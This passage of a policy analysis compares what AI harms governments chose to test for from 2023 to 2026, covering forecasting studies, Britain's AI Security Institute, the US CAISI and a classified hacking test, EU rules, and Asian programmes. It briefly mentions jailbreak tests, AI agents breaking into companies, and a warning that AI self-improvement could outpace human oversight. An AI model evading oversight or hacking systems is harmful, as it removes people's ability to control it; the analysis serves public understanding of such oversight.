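|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
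| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard such work is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

These mistakes suggest that a government should test for dangerous abilities without waiting for experts to predict them, and that it should not treat a new ability as proof that novices can use it.

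A single median makes the forecasts of epidemics look more settled than they are. In the earlier study, experts said the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. After o3 had done so, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak, and the median was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% when the forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial. The two studies asked different people and used slightly different definitions, but experts' answers to hypothetical questions seem to be a poor guide to what forecasters will think once the hypothetical event has happened.

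The forecasters also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter putting it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more. In the earlier worked example, a tenfold difference was enough to change which test a government should buy. The estimates also include accidental laboratory leaks, so only part of the risk involves AI.

A government can't solve this by listening only to the most accurate forecasters, because in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship with views on existential risk.

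### Whether public priorities should count

Suppose a poll finds that people want the government to test how chatbots handle personal data before it tests them for weapons knowledge. Some may think a weapons attack is very unlikely, and on that factual question the government can reasonably give more weight to people who have studied the subject. Others may accept the experts' probabilities but care more about privacy, which is a value judgment that scientific expertise can't settle.

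The experts' rankings also contain judgements of this second type. MIT FutureTech's severity scale puts a total surveillance state on the same level as more than a million deaths. Whether those are equally bad is a moral question, and 272 AI specialists have no special authority to answer it. The public has a good claim to be heard, particularly because the same experts judged ordinary users and bystanders to be most vulnerable to AI's risks and among the least responsible for dealing with them.

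There are also good reasons not to set the programme's priorities by poll. A majority may care little about discrimination against a small minority, which would still be entitled to protection. Most people have never had a reason to think about engineered viruses, and some of the relevant evidence is secret. Answers that change depending on whether the question uses percentages or odds are also a weak basis for those priorities.

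A better approach would be to use evidence to estimate how likely each harm is, and to ask the public how bad each would be. For the second part, a government could bring together a few dozen randomly chosen citizens for several days, which would work better than a short poll. The citizens would question specialists who disagree, then weigh particular harms against one another, such as 10,000 unfair job rejections against one death. The two parts would not be fully separate, because experts' own fears can influence their estimates when there is little data. But ministers would know which parts of their ranking came from evidence and which from a choice about values, and could explain to the public why they had departed from its priorities.

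## What governments have chosen to test, 2023 to 2026

Few governments have separated evidence from values in this way. Most have published a list of risks with a sentence or two of reasons, then revised it when ministers or circumstances changed. The lists still show roughly what each programme tests, and the dates of the revisions give some clue to their causes.

### Britain: from safety to security

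Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine almost the whole range of harms. The announcement covered everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute's founding paper named four subjects for its tests: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control.

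The first full set of results, in May 2024, was much narrower. The institute tested five models on their knowledge of chemistry and biology and their ability to hack, act as agents and resist jailbreaks. Several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and basic jailbreaks worked on all five. The results did not cover bias or misinformation, although in February the institute had described a small study of whether models gave different career advice to people from different backgrounds.

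Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

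Kyle gave several reasons in the letter. He wrote that the abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. This was true and is a good reason to test for weapons and hacking, but it doesn't make biased decisions less harmful. He also said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, without citing a poll.

His last reason was that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named its work on AI assurance (checking that AI products are safe to use) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for grants to reduce bias. This work addressed bias, but neither scheme tested major new models before their release. The competition offered up to £400,000 when it opened in October 2023, while the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million.

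Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had cut bias from its institute's scope. He asked whether the government still had a plan for the social harms it had promised to tackle. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a downgrade of ethical considerations.

In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The 2023 remit contradicts this, but the May 2024 results partly support it. The critics were right that ministers had withdrawn a promise, although the institute had done little to keep it.

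Politics probably affected the timing of the name change. Three days before Kyle's announcement, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. These events don't prove Britain changed the name to please Washington, and the institute had already been doing security work for more than a year.

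The change also left more social harms in the programme than the headlines suggested. A new criminal misuse team began working with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes that affect ordinary people. The institute's May 2025 research agenda included AI's influence on people's opinions and behaviour, the subject of its persuasion experiments with almost 77,000 adults. The institute could still study disinformation, as long as it treated the subject as a question of influence and security.

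### A test that British law prevented

In Britain, nobody could lawfully test whether a model would make sexual images of children, so developers and charities had to wait until such images appeared online and then try to remove them.

In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise organisations to test whether AI models can generate child abuse images. These organisations could include AI developers and child protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes such images. The amendment also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The foundation had just reported that confirmed cases of AI-generated child abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year.

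Evidence of present harm did change policy in this case. The amendment is also a reason to be cautious when reading a list of tests, which may omit a harm because testing for it would be illegal.

### The United States: "demonstrable risks"

The Biden administration announced its own institute in November 2023, as part of NIST. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The American institute was therefore already testing mostly for security risks before Donald Trump returned to office.

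In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

The examples in that list have more in common as threats to national security than as "demonstrable" risks. A paired test of job applications can demonstrate discrimination more directly than a set of questions can demonstrate that someone would succeed in making a weapon. The word "demonstrable" does help explain why loss of control was missing, because a tester can demonstrate only some of what loss of control would require.

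A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The administration still cared about other kinds of false and biased answers, and an executive order that July required the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

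A government can therefore remove a category from its official guidance and still test for the part that worries ministers. CAISI's result may well be accurate, but testing only for one country's propaganda reveals little about misinformation in general.

### A secret test of hacking

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives national security agencies a larger part in testing. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis by Mingyan Liu, describes a process with roughly these steps:

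1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides whether a model's abilities are above a classified threshold.
3. If they are, the government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before anybody else.

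The last step is meant to let a power company use a strong hacking model to find its own weaknesses before criminals get a similar one. The whole process is voluntary for the developer.

The order came before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins of July 2026, so those incidents did not prompt it, but they made it look more urgent. Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August, weeks after the break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

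The White House's AI framework is unclassified but still unpublished, and its tests and thresholds are classified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so the companies that the government will test know more about the rules than the public does.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Several weeks later the White House refused to release key documents, despite its agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

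It makes sense to keep the hacking tasks secret, and perhaps the threshold too. Publishing the tasks would spoil the test and might give attackers ideas, and a developer who knew the threshold could hold a model back just enough to avoid a review. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as who runs the tests and what happens when a model exceeds the threshold.

Liu mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with technical skill can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists analysis proposes that research centres such as MITRE check the assessments. These centres already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers, but they depend on government contracts, so they are better placed to resist pressure from a company than from the Defense Department. The analysis also recommends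 that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, because at present nobody can tell why one company gets early access and its competitor doesn't.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers the companies' own internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is also voluntary, and it doesn't add any category of harm to the government's own tests.

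### Seventeen days without early access

After almost three years of building tests, Britain's AISI found that it might have no new American models to use them on. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to let American officials test new models before AISI did. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The reports were 17 days apart, but the interruption may have lasted longer, and for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 it began before the first report.

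Stan reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the government wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. This concern is reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in software can find them in the software American hospitals use, and each additional group with access increases the chance of a leak. But a second team of testers might notice a danger the first had missed.

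Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for companies developing the most powerful models, but in September 2026 early access still depended on those companies' consent.

Waiting for an American review could also prevent British testing altogether. If the Americans used their full 30 days and AISI then needed another 14, a developer would have to hold its model back for more than six weeks to satisfy both, while competitors could release theirs. AISI could still test open models, but those usually trail the best closed ones.

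New evidence about harms did not cause the interruption. A programme can rank hacking first and have excellent tests for it, but still be unable to examine the most important model.

### Britain's warning about oversight

Kyle's 2025 letter raised the possibility that models themselves might become a danger only near the end. By November 2026 it was at the top of the prime minister's agenda. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), had warned him about AI that develops better AI.

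The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for much more capable systems.

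*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the evidence in the letter. OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development.

Both figures come from companies that sell AI, and neither directly measures how fast research is progressing. An agent can use a lot of computing power and discover little. Anthropic also based its estimate partly on ratings from its own models. The figures are good evidence that companies now rely heavily on AI to build AI, but weaker evidence that people are about to lose control of the process. The directors' uncertainty therefore seems right, and ministers should mention it whenever they repeat the warning.

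Burnham published the letter on November 30. He also told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though the rise may partly reflect officials looking harder for signs of AI.

The Prime Minister's Office announced four principles that Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027:

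- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

The third principle would matter most to a testing institute, especially one that has just lost and regained access to new models. The fourth is too vague to test. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which may show whether the principles lead to specific tests.

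The government also said that its Budget had provided £500 million on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. This money is for testing advanced models, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear from these totals how much will pay for tests, let alone for tests of loss of control. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so British testing remained voluntary.

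### The European Union: tests that companies must run

The EU relies on developers to do most of the testing. Under its code of practice, developers of the most powerful models assess four systemic risks, including weapons and harmful manipulation, and report the results to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

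The AI Office gained its powers to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. It can now evaluate models, appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

To use those powers, the office needs its own tests. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for each of the four risks, for harms to society and for testing agents. That is a small sum for six areas of work, given that one laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million.

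The law protects the EU from the problem that Britain had in September. An American official can ask a company not to share a model with Brussels, but a company that complied would risk a fine or the loss of European customers. The drawback is that developers choose and run most of the tests. A developer that tests half-heartedly will find less, and the AI Office has to know enough to notice when that happens.

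Discrimination is not among the four risks, partly because the AI Act separately places duties on companies that sell or use AI to select job applicants. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties, possibly until December 2027, while keeping the rules for the most powerful models on schedule.

### Programmes that test everyday products

Singapore's approach focuses on the products people use. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models and completed it in January 2026 after a public consultation. The kit covers false statements, undesirable content, leaks of private data and malicious prompts. It grew out of a pilot in which 16 specialist firms tested the applications of 17 organisations, including banks and hospitals.

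The authority reasoned that a hospital building a chatbot on a commercial model can't change how the model works, but it can check whether the chatbot gives the right visiting hours or reveals a patient's name. A test of the underlying model would miss mistakes that come from the hospital's documents or instructions.

Singapore has also tested for a form of bias that American tests tend to miss. In late 2024 it invited people from nine Asian countries to try to make four models produce stereotypes about their own cultures, in English and in local languages. The exercise measured what models say about groups of people. Singapore would need paired tests to find out whether the same stereotypes affect the models' decisions.

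In September 2024, Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety that covers ten subjects, including toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, privacy, security and data quality. The guide is advice to companies, who decide how much of it to follow. With about 23 staff, the institute could hardly have run ten kinds of test on every new model.

India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other organisations. The projects it supports include detecting deepfakes and measuring gender bias in language models that advise farmers. These are sensible choices because India has many languages and many of the people affected will use a chatbot built on somebody else's model.

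South Korea's programme lies somewhere between these and the British one. When the institute opened in November 2024, the science ministry gave it three broad subjects: the technical limitations of AI, misuse, and loss of control. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

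China tests content more strictly than any of them. The 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, which later became a national standard, told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 listed risks. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The requirements also dealt with unnecessary refusals:

| Type of question | Minimum number of questions | Required result |
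|---|---|---|
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Other governments could adopt the test in the second row, which stops a chatbot from passing by refusing every question. But some of the questions a Chinese service must answer are about China's political system and history, and acceptable answers must agree with the government's position. A high score can therefore reflect obedience to the state as well as safety.

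Version 2.0 of China's AI safety governance framework, published in September 2025, also discusses the extreme risks of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and of losing control of AI. The framework is guidance, whereas a company has to pass the content tests before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

### Tests that countries run together

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

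In one joint exercise, members tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The tests covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy violations, copyright and resistance to jailbreaks. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the testers found that people still needed to check the grades other models gave.

A later exercise in 2025 tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking, each taking the subject closest to its own programme. The exercises work best as a way to agree on methods, because testing a model that anyone can already download shows the members nothing about the next one.

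### Which programme covers which harm

In this table, "Yes" means a programme's published priorities name the harm. "Partial" means they cover only part of it or include it under a broader heading. "No" means the harm is not a published priority, though Britain and the United States may still test for it, since both keep some of their tests secret. The EU column covers the rules for the most powerful models, and the last three columns cover Singapore's starter kit, Japan's guide and China's content requirements.

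| | UK | US | EU | Singapore | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misinformation | Partial | Partial | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Discriminatory decisions | No | No | No | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Illegal advice | Yes | Partial | No | Partial | Partial | Partial |
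| CBRNE uplift | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Existential risk | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Who runs most of the tests | Government | Government | Developers | Companies using AI | Companies | Companies offering chatbots |

The last row helps explain the others. Governments that run their own tests have chosen a few dangerous abilities, while those that write instructions for companies have chosen the everyday harms that a company can check for. Adding "fairness" to a guide takes far less work than testing every major model for it, so Japan's many "Yes" entries don't mean that it tests more than Britain.

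### Why the programmes differ

Britain and Singapore have few testing priorities in common, even though they belong to the same network, have run joint tests and can read the same research. This suggests that evidence alone does not determine what governments choose to test.

Each programme's list of tests resembles the work that the body in charge already does. The NSA, which already deals with cyberattacks, is largely responsible for America's new hacking test. China's content rules come from officials who already policed the internet, and Singapore's kit comes from an authority that helps businesses adopt technology. Officials tend to see a new technology as a version of a problem they already handle, and they hire experts in that problem.

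A small country without a leading AI developer may add almost nothing by repeating Britain's tests of what models know about weapons, but a good deal by testing chatbots in its own languages. Britain can use the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to judge whether a model's scientific advice is dangerous. Few other countries have such a laboratory or would get an unreleased model to test there.

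The argument about existing regulators explains these choices less well, because governments apply it unevenly. Britain has an equality regulator and passed bias to other bodies, but it also has the National Cyber Security Centre and still made hacking one of AISI's main subjects. A consistent government would have asked, for both harms, whether the existing body could examine new models by itself.

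Changes over time show the effect of politics most clearly. Britain dropped bias in February 2025 and the American plan dropped misinformation that July because both governments had changed their minds about what a safety institute was for. No study in those months had found that either harm had gone away, and some experiments from 2025 found gaps of several percentage points in models' hiring recommendations.

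Evidence seems to have influenced governments more on hacking and loss of control. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies, his task force told developers to report security incidents. The Straits Times described this as an apparent shift in his position. Burnham cited his institute's letter and the recent attacks when he made control of AI a higher priority.

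Break-ins at named companies gave both leaders a specific incident to respond to. Discrimination rarely produces one, so a government that waits for an incident before changing its priorities will tend to add tests for sudden harms and leave out gradual ones, regardless of which do more damage.
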